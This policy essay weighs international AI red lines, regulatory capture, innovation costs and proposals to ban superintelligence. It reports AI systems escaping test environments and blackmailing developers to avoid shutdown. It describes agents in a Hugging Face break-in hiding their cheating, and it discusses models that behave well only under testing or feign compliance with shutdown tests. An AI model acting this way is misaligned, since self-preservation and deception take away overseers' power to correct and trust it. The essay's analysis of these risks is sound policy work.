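| | Prohibitions on uses | Prohibitions on capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 90 | 24 |
| Share in binding law | about half | about a fifth |
| Share that name a way to detect breaches | about half | about two-fifths |

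The international debate is mostly about what AI models can do, and many proponents of red lines want a developer to prove before release that its model can't do something dangerous. The jurisdictions in the study, however, mostly forbid particular uses, so their authorities usually have to wait until someone breaks the rules. None of the prohibitions was triggered by a defined level of capability. Governments therefore have far more experience writing the red lines that human-rights groups want than the ones that would prevent a loss of control.

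Much of that experience falls outside the campaign's six domains, which cover 43% of the prohibitions. The Athens Roundtable's seven domains cover 54%, although the researchers could look for only six of them because they had excluded military AI. The difference comes mainly from surveillance. Nine of the twelve prohibitions on surveillance fit none of the campaign's six domains, and eight of those nine come from Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. Schwab and colleagues call these the largest body of binding law on AI prohibitions in their sample.

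Proponents can use the same study to defend their priorities. It contains only one prohibition on AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction and none on offensive cyber capabilities. If governments are already banning some present harms at home, international negotiators might do more good by concentrating on dangers national laws miss. This argument is reasonable for Europeans, whom Article 5 partly protects, but much weaker for people elsewhere, since only a handful of the surveillance bans come from outside the EU.

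Even the existing bans may protect people less than the totals suggest. Of all 127 prohibitions, 56% do not specify who would detect a breach. Of the remainder, only 14% (about eight prohibitions) give that job to someone other than the regulated party. The bans that allow no exceptions, and so look most like red lines, are particularly weak on detection, with 27 of the 39 specifying no means of it.

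The researchers also left out defence and national security, because AI laws often exempt them and many of the relevant rules are secret. Some of the most intrusive surveillance happens under those exemptions. The researchers studied what the rules require, not whether anyone obeys them. One of the five authors works for The Future Society, which helped to organise the Global Call, but the finding about the six domains hardly makes the campaign look good.

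### Putting both kinds of harm on one list

Negotiators can cover present and future harms in the same document. Five coalitions of civil society groups did this after the Geneva Dialogue, in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They asked for prohibitions or moratoria on biometric mass surveillance, harmful social scoring and manipulative design. They also asked for them on AI that enables lethal force and AI that meaningfully increases the threat from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their common test was whether international human rights law could ever justify the use.

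The Global Call also had to cover both kinds of harm to attract its supporters. A letter solely about runaway AI would probably have put off signatories such as ChildSafeNet and the director general of Reporters Without Borders. One solely about surveillance would have offered little to the computer scientists who fear losing control of AI. CIVICUS Lens' *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* describes how the call offered examples instead of a definitive list. This let everyone join but postponed the choice between their priorities until the workshops.

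Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, raised both catastrophic risk and present harms when he opened a session of the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026. He said he shared industry insiders' fear that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, and he called AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "too powerful" (Türk, 2026, *HRC63*). He demanded that, "at a minimum", the countries hosting AI and those in its supply chains agree on red lines (Citizen Digital, *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*). He also asked for independent verification, and for attention to AI's effects on jobs, democracy and the environment.

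It is hard to dismiss Türk as an industry spokesman, because he complained that a handful of men had almost unlimited power over AI and that delay benefited only the large technology companies and their backers. Global Issues reports that in an open letter a week later, he called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" both for addressing existing harms and for preventing advanced models from bypassing human safeguards.

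A future harm can quickly become a present one. Türk said he was horrified by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August, and he called for an urgent ban on weapons that take lives without human involvement. If the reports are accurate, people who campaigned against such weapons years ago were trying to protect victims who were then hypothetical.

But Türk, though a human-rights official, kept his firmest language for weapons and catastrophe. He asked for red lines immediately after discussing existential risk, and then said that people "also need to consider" AI's effects on work and democracy. Later in the speech, he named Angola, Myanmar and Serbia as countries where digital surveillance was becoming a more powerful tool of repression, but he didn't propose a red line against it.

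### What would a trade cost?

Governments may prefer the six domains because a ban on mass surveillance would directly restrict what some governments do. In 2023 the Human Rights Council adopted a resolution calling for AI systems to use data in line with human rights law. Manila Bulletin's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency* reports that China and India dissociated themselves from it, and that China's representative complained of "controversial content". Neither demanded a vote, so the resolution passed. A treaty, however, doesn't bind states that stay out of it.

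Suppose an agreement without a surveillance ban is worth V, and the ban would add S. Suppose also that including the ban lowers the chance of agreement from p to r. Negotiators should include it when

r(V + S) > pV, or S/V > p/r − 1

If including the ban lowers the chance of an agreement from 40% to 30%, the ban has to be worth at least a third as much as everything else in the agreement. If the chance falls to 10%, it has to be worth at least three times as much. Someone who expects AI to escape human control within a few years will place enormous value on the rest of the agreement and accept giving up the ban to improve its chances, but someone whose relatives are in prison because of a camera network may not.

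S also depends on whether anyone would obey the ban. People in a secure autocracy might lose almost nothing if an unenforced ban were dropped. People would lose more where courts and protest still have some effect, because they would have one less text to cite. Simmons found that human rights treaties helped most in such countries.

The people making the trade also have a conflict of interest. A government that runs a surveillance network might object that banning such networks is too contentious, and the people it watches would not be in the negotiations to disagree. The government's objection would show how hard the ban would be to negotiate, but not how much harm the ban would prevent.

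Countries could avoid this trade-off by signing two agreements, a narrow one that includes the leading AI powers and a rights-based one among those willing to accept it. The narrow agreement could state that nothing in it permits violations of human rights. Human-rights groups would still have good reason to be wary, because the governments that joined the rights-based agreement would mostly be those that needed it least, and campaigners would lose much of their leverage over the rest once the narrow one was signed.

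## Would red lines slow innovation or protect those already ahead?

Governments can also refuse red lines because they want more AI, and sooner. On 24 September 2025, two days after the Global Call launched, President Trump's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke at the UN Security Council. Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that he rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, he also called existential risk an "ideological fixation" and wanted American AI to become the global benchmark. SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he justified this position the following February by arguing that people would miss out on the benefits of AI if it were "subject to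 bureaucracies and centralised control".

Trump is slightly more open to managing AI's risks. On 19 November 2026, Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* that the president had told foreign leaders AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

Critics who say red lines would hurt innovation make two separate objections. One is that prohibitions sacrifice benefits and let rivals who ignore them take the lead. The other is that rules protect whoever is already ahead, because newcomers can't afford to comply or aren't allowed to catch up. A leading AI company could lose from the first effect and gain from the second, so its support for a rule proves very little by itself.

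### What a delay could cost

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development, but he also gives the best short account of the benefits at stake. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent 5% of those deaths, 3 million more people would die because of a one-year delay. To save as many lives on average, the delay would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people by about 0.04 percentage points. Anyone who takes the catastrophe seriously would consider that a small reduction, but someone who thinks the risk is negligible can oppose the delay without being callous.

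The calculation looks very different for most of the proposed red lines. Banning machines that can launch nuclear missiles would not delay any medical treatment. A ban on AI help with biological weapons would hold back a little useful research, because a cautious developer will also turn away some vaccine researchers. In the formula for early bans, C is tiny in the first case and modest in the second.

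Broad rules can reduce innovation. In a 2023 paper, Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied French labour laws that apply from 50 employees and found that firms just below the threshold were less likely to innovate. They estimated that the laws lowered innovation across the economy by about 5%, almost entirely by discouraging incremental improvements. But those laws make it more expensive for firms in every industry to grow, while a ban on social scoring outlaws one product without raising the cost of others.

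### If only one side stops

The worry about rivals is harder to dismiss. Amodei (2026) himself raises it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and a country that stopped alone for a year would probably lose it altogether.

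Proponents reply that a shared rule removes this penalty, since nobody falls behind by obeying a limit that binds everyone. Employees of frontier AI companies made the same argument in a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 of them have now signed. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

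This request is modest, because the employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, signed but warned that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

The American government's objection may also be narrower than Kratsios made it sound. The day before his speech, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI verification system. A government that offers to help enforce one prohibition cannot think all of them are bad for innovation. It seems to object mainly to a world authority over AI, which most red lines don't strictly need. (Whether Washington and Beijing could agree on any is a matter for their own talks.)

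### Do rules make big companies bigger?

The best evidence on concentration comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, more than 27,000 popular websites used. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining the most.

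The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

The change was larger for apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. Both studies mostly compare a market before and after the law, so other events in 2018 may explain part of the change. Still, they suggest that big technology companies may have something to gain from regulation.

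That evidence applies much less to narrow prohibitions. GDPR covers almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, including a two-person app studio, and it requires continuing work. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would require nothing from the studio. The cost of a narrow prohibition comes from proving compliance. If a treaty requires developers to show in advance that their models can't do something, somebody has to pay for the tests.

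Suppose that an audit costs $5 million, and that a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour and gets 40% of their top speed:

| Size of the training run | Cost of renting the chips | Audit as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | $14 million | 36% |
| 10²⁶ operations | $140 million | 3.6% |
| 10²⁷ operations | $1.4 billion | 0.4% |

Proponents say that these fixed costs would fall mainly on frontier developers, who can afford them. That is true with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but at 10²⁵ the audit would be a serious burden for a start-up. As chips get cheaper, any fixed threshold will also cover smaller companies each year. Regulators can't simply set the threshold very high, because Kaplan's figures show that Anthropic has advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ operations.

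This dispute has already reached Congress. In October, David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, attacked a draft bill written by Anthropic that would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). The numbers above give his objection some support.

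### How to recognise regulatory capture

Sacks's broader charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape a rule to serve themselves when it was meant to restrain them. In the classic account, from 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation on purpose, because the state can do things for them that they can't do alone, such as keeping out competitors.

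Knowing whether a company's leaders believe what they say about safety wouldn't settle much, because red lines could benefit the company either way. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays were supported both by Baptists, who were sincere, and by bootleggers, who made money from them.

A rule can also benefit both the public and the company that backs it. DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, supported international limits in 1986, when it was well placed to sell the substitutes. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted the chemicals, and the ozone layer is recovering.

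One way to judge a company's support for a red line is to look at the rule and at what the company gives up. We have more reason to suspect the company of protecting its own position if it already complies, if the rule would burden smaller rivals proportionately more, or if the rule shields it from lawsuits or stricter laws. We have less reason if the rule burdens the market leader most and the company accepts that burden before anyone has to.

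### Amodei's September plan

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law prevented this. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and acknowledged that people had accused the company of regulatory capture.

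Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down whenever they liked, since they were the ones building the most advanced AI, but he objected to the favours they wanted in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him accusing them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed an approval process that would override product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause.

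The charge that a joint slowdown would be a cartel has some merit, because rivals that delay their next products together save a great deal of money. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, noted that a race costing billions may not be the best sales pitch. Amodei's essay promised time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public; an equal slowdown by everyone would preserve its lead.

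But Sacks told the companies to agree among themselves not to build superintelligence, and competitors who make such an agreement risk breaking antitrust law. If each company slowed down without an agreement, it would suffer the penalty the employees described. A government rule avoids both problems, so even a company with no interest in a cartel has a good reason to want such a rule.

Product liability does least to restrain small companies that could cause very large harms, because a start-up worth $50 million that causes $1 billion of damage can pay at most 5% of it. Liability also can't be enforced after a catastrophe that destroys the courts.

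### The November plan

On 30 November Amodei outlined five principles for legislation. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and they differ in whom they would burden most:

| Principle | Who would probably find it hardest |
|---|---|
| Assess risks when training or internal use of a frontier model begins | Smaller companies near the frontier, because much of the cost is fixed |
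| Let government or licensed testers examine models, with power to block training or release | Whichever company has the riskiest model, if the testers are fair |
| Admit embedded evaluators | Smaller companies (Anthropic already has them) |
| Wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one | The company with the strongest new model |
| Block models whose capabilities outrun their safeguards | Companies with small safety teams |

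Sacks called this regulatory capture too. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his complaint that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He is right that fixed costs would burden a company trying to break into the leading group more than they would burden Anthropic. But the outline doesn't cover small custom models unless Congress defines the frontier as broadly as the October draft did.

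Amodei's outline also leaves out two protections that a company seeking capture would want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further, and that compliance should not protect companies from liability. The liability position directly answers Sacks's September complaint about product liability. The position on state law is a change from the October draft, which would have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The drafting may have been careless, or the company may have backed down, but the bill's final text matters more than Amodei's essay.

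Anthropic has already postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, paused general releases of new frontier models, and begun moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait only 14 days before using a new model to help build the next, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. If Anthropic produced a frontier model every 120 days, the 14-day wait would take up 12% of that time, while the wait Amodei wants in law would take up 50% to 75%.

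Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors weren't alarmed, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. The sacrifice also looks smaller given METR's finding that the pace of AI development at Anthropic had roughly doubled. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted that finding with Amodei's calls to slow down. If a year's work now takes six months, a six-week delay uses up less than a quarter of the time saved.

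The November plan doesn't look like capture, although parts of it would help established companies. The waiting period is the best evidence of good faith, because it would set back whoever is ahead the most. OpenAI's proposal from the same day looks more like capture. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but they named no government role and no means of enforcement, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). Pachocki's common limits have the same weakness. An agreement that the leading companies police themselves is much closer to the cartel Sacks described than a law with an outside enforcer would be.

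Sacks's motives deserve the same scrutiny as Amodei's, because he is a venture capitalist and people who invest in start-ups gain from light rules. He could still be right about the 10²⁵ threshold. But since both men have a stake in the rules, somebody else should draft the law. Noah (2026) recommends roughly this in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*.

The employee letter is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because its signatories include Sutskever and John Schulman, who work at younger companies trying to catch up with the leaders. But these start-ups are well funded, and a letter from employees of frontier companies would not include people from the smallest competitors.

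### Could open-weight models become illegal?

Some red lines would be a bigger problem than any audit fee for developers that publish their models' weights. Anyone can download such a model, remove its safeguards and run it on a private computer. The developer can't promise that the model will refuse a forbidden request, and can't shut it down. If applied strictly, the termination principle in the FAQ would rule out publishing the weights of any model powerful enough for people to lose control of it. A small developer could comply with a red line on how AI is used, but however careful it was, it could not recall downloaded copies of its model.

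Arthur Mensch runs Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, he argued that Europe should regulate the products people build with AI and not the underlying models. He thought companies making those products would then demand safer models, and developers would compete to supply them. His company benefits from this position, but the argument is also a coherent case for drawing red lines around how people use AI rather than how models behave. It works well for social scoring but badly for a model that copies itself, because such a model can do harm without being built into a product.

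*An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026), which appeared on the day of Amodei's September essay, proposes requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, believes Amodei is sincere and thinks this law would actually slow AI development while demanding a real sacrifice. The proposal is a clever test of sincerity because the leading companies would lose the most, but it seems much worse as a safety rule than the problem it addresses. It would make every mistake permanent, and because it would exempt models that companies keep for themselves, it would encourage them to hide their best ones.

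### An unequal bargain

Countries can be locked out as well as companies, as many governments have seen before. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises only the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers. Other countries that join give up nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but all five still have nuclear weapons more than half a century later.

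India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred other members from acquiring them. In 1998, after India's second round of nuclear tests, the prime minister's adviser Jaswant Singh defended the decision in an article called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". India has also been wary of early restrictions on AI, and its AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, include the principle "Innovation over Restraint". A treaty that capped AI just above the level of today's American and Chinese models would remind Indian officials of the nuclear treaty.

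An unequal treaty can still be worth joining. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. A country that gave them up is safer if its neighbours did the same. Rejecting AI red lines wouldn't make countries equal either, because a poor country could still depend on a foreign supplier. The "sovereign AI ecosystems" that Kratsios offered to help partners build were to run on American infrastructure.

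Many red lines don't have the NPT's flaw. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons ban them for everyone, including the great powers, and a ban on social scoring or AI-controlled nuclear launches could do the same. Where a rule costs poor countries more, negotiators can compensate them. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and rich countries later set up a fund to pay for the switch.

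### Limits on capability and automated research

These replies mostly fail when the red line limits what AI is able to do. Banning a few outcomes doesn't affect most products, but banning a general ability also blocks its good uses. Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and its models did much of the searching. A model that can find those problems can also help an attacker, so a strict ban on offensive hacking ability would have outlawed the models Anthropic used.

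Automated AI research is the hardest case. Banning it could mean giving up enormous benefits, including the cures Amodei describes if they depend on better AI, and a government that cheated could gain an enormous advantage. A shared rule keeps those who comply from falling behind only if the others stop too, and inspectors would find this ban particularly hard to check.

The ban could also protect incumbents by forcing smaller rivals to hire more researchers. Experienced AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and the leading companies employ a large share of them. A start-up with ten people might use automated research to do the work of a hundred, but under the ban it would have to hire the other ninety. Without a ban, however, the companies with the most chips can run the most automated researchers, so it is unclear which policy would leave the industry more concentrated.

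Capability thresholds give regulators a lot of power over competition. Parekh describes Amodei's proposals for testing and pacing, taken together, as close to a licence to train, because an agency could block a model before it was trained, even without an imminent risk. That power could prevent disasters, but a captured agency could also use it to hold back a challenger by finding the challenger's safeguards inadequate. Outsiders would struggle to tell which was happening because the evidence would be confidential.

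Much would depend on whether the limit covered existing models. If governments exempted models trained before it took effect, as with the NPT's 1967 cutoff, the leading companies could keep selling systems that nobody else was allowed to build. If governments applied the limit to existing models too, those companies would have to withdraw products that customers already depend on, and would have a strong reason to lobby for a higher limit.

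## Are red lines too weak, and should superintelligence be banned outright?

Some of the people most worried about AI think a few narrow prohibitions would restrict far too little. They want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, either permanently or until scientists know how to control it. They argue that a rule against self-replication will not restrain a system that is better than people at finding ways around rules.

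### Why stop before training?

Their argument starts from the claim that nobody knows how to control an AI much cleverer than its developers. A behaviour red line takes effect when a system does something forbidden, or shows in a test that it could. The developer of an ordinary system then has time to correct it or switch it off. But a superintelligent system might not cross the line until it was confident that nobody could stop it, so the first clear breach would come too late for the developer to act.

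Testing the system beforehand may not help, because a system that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. The July break-in at Hugging Face offers some evidence of this. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions. Investigators found out anyway, so the incident doesn't prove that deception can defeat testing, but the same methods might not catch a more skilful deceiver.

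If both claims are right, governments have to draw the line before anyone trains such a system, because afterwards they would need to control every copy of it and every computer that could run it.

The best-known defence of the first claim is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that developers grow modern AI more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well on the examples it sees, but nobody chooses the resulting goals or can read them off afterwards. People similarly evolved a taste for sugar because it contained energy, but later invented sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals could kill everyone without hating anyone, because people would be in its way or might build a rival.

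Critics reply that developers will have many weaker systems to learn from first. Yudkowsky and Soares think this practice will help less than it seems to, because methods that work on a system too weak to escape may fail on the first one strong enough to do so, and nobody would get a second attempt. This is the main point of disagreement, and experiments on today's models cannot settle it.

Supporters of a ban don't all share the book's near-certainty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a ban. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at everything. That is a large minority, though most respondents gave a lower figure.

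### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, a month after the Global Call launched, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

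The Future of Life Institute has collected more than 71,000 signatures for a statement against building superintelligence for now. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group to sign an open letter about AI safety, with five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from left and right. They include Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the institute's own polling found 64% support for the position and 5% for the status quo.

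The conditions are harder to apply than they look. Finke points out that governments could disagree with a panel of experts about how cautious to be or which risks matter; they might worry about unemployment while the experts focused on rogue AI. Companies would also try hard to meet the condition, whether or not doing so served its purpose. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke examined sets criteria for ending the whole agreement, so negotiators would have no model to copy. "Strong public buy-in" is even vaguer, since the Statement doesn't specify which countries' publics must agree or how their agreement would be measured.

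Experts now disagree about whether the danger is serious at all, so they are unlikely to reach a broad consensus soon. A conditional ban could therefore last much longer than some signatories expect.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The Statement leaves open how governments would enforce a prohibition. Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty to enforce one. It would forbid countries from developing superintelligence or permitting anything that would "materially advance toward" it.

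Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so they add a legal presumption: if a developer breaks the treaty's limits without authorisation, the other parties assume that it is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, the limits would therefore matter far more than the definition:

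- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
- Anyone training a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring, and may use only techniques on an official list.
- Nobody may keep computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. (Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

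These limits are strict enough to stop anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using most of the AI they already have, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If that continued, an unmonitored cluster could match a model at today's limit much sooner:

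| Further years of research | Time 16 chips would need |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years |
| 1 | 20 months |
| 2 | 6.7 months |
| 3 | 2.2 months |

A single discovery could suddenly shorten this. Today's language models are built on a design called the transformer. By one estimate, it cut the computing power required by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years' progress at the usual rate.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They think governments could enforce the restrictions because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies. The United States and China would run the treaty through a council on which each had a veto. If sanctions failed to stop a violator, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede"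 its work.

The halt could last for decades. It might end once researchers had spent years solving AI alignment problems and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and they propose working towards the treaty in stages, starting with transparency.

One of their warnings looks more pressing than it did in 2025. The treaty mainly controls training, and they wanted governments to act before AI could automate much of AI research. After that, governments would also have to control how people run existing models, which would be more invasive. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance, so a treaty signed now might need such controls from the start.

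### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

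The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had announced a broader definition three weeks earlier in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It included systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks. Some people would say today's chatbots already do that.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

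The ban would also cover "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which the bill defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions an AI's capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans and modify its own functions. The list also includes the ability to hack into computers and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

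Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* compares the penalties to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes the best criticism of the bill. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the six traits, inside a company or outside it. Yet the sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By the sponsors' account, the leading developers are already building what the bill forbids. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

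A defender could answer that "automate" means doing the whole job without people, and that OpenAI's staff still set its research priorities. That reading would exempt current systems for now, but it is hard to reconcile with the press release. It also doesn't resolve the problem with deception, since a chatbot that can write a convincing scam email arguably has the capacity to deceive humans. Because the bill covers possession, even a hobbyist who downloaded such a model could violate it. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, but its list of traits would permanently ban much of it.

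Some people who build these systems support the bill anyway. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn’t be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but asked for a "more measured approach". Fortune considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

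In November, Casar suggested a smaller measure, posting "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He then said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" against it should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republican votes. According to Reason, when the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

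Casar's smaller bill could restrict AI companies sooner than a ban on superintelligence would. Nobody has built superintelligence, but the leading companies all use AI to improve AI. If the bill banned any such use, it would interrupt their daily work. If it banned only research done without human involvement, the companies could carry on by having an employee approve everything.

### Why the Global Call leaves out extinction

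Several people who otherwise welcomed the Global Call were disappointed that it doesn't mention extinction. Segerie replied that the team had hesitated a lot over the word, but that putting it at the centre would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing.

The team chose to write about losing "meaningful human control" instead. Segerie called this "the precursor to most worst-case scenarios, including extinction". Advisers and early signatories had also told the team that policymakers and the public found loss of control more concrete. Segerie is right about the precursor, because an AI trying to kill everyone would first have to escape human control. People could also lose control permanently but survive, which would still be terrible.

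A minister may understand "loss of control" as a chatbot that insults customers or a drone that flies off course, while a MIRI researcher understands it as human extinction. The minister will probably want a product-safety rule, and the researcher will want a halt to training. Habryka had this danger in mind when he accused the campaign of "tactical conflations". Segerie answered that the FAQ makes it fairly clear what people are signing, but conceded that Habryka might be right about future conflict among the signatories.

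The Statement on Superintelligence has a milder version of the same problem. Its signatories agree that nobody should build superintelligence now, but one may object because it could kill everyone and another because it would put people out of work. They could disagree about whether to build it as soon as the experts declared it safe.

Segerie also argued that a red line on self-improvement can stop superintelligence before anyone builds it, because the line would apply to the systems that lead to it. This would answer the objection that red lines act too late, but only if the line were worded more strictly than in the FAQ. The FAQ exempts self-improvement that people have explicitly authorised, so a company could reach superintelligence without crossing the line if its managers approved each round.

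The FAQ's termination principle comes closer to a ban. It would prohibit systems that people can't immediately shut down after losing control of them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can control a superintelligence, no developer could honestly satisfy this principle. But a developer might pass a shutdown test with a system that cooperated only for the test, so someone who doesn't trust the test will still want to stop the training.

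### What would a ban cost?

The objection that red lines are vague applies equally to an outright ban. Segerie wrote that superintelligence is "also very blurry" and that developers might reach it gradually, without any obvious moment to stop.

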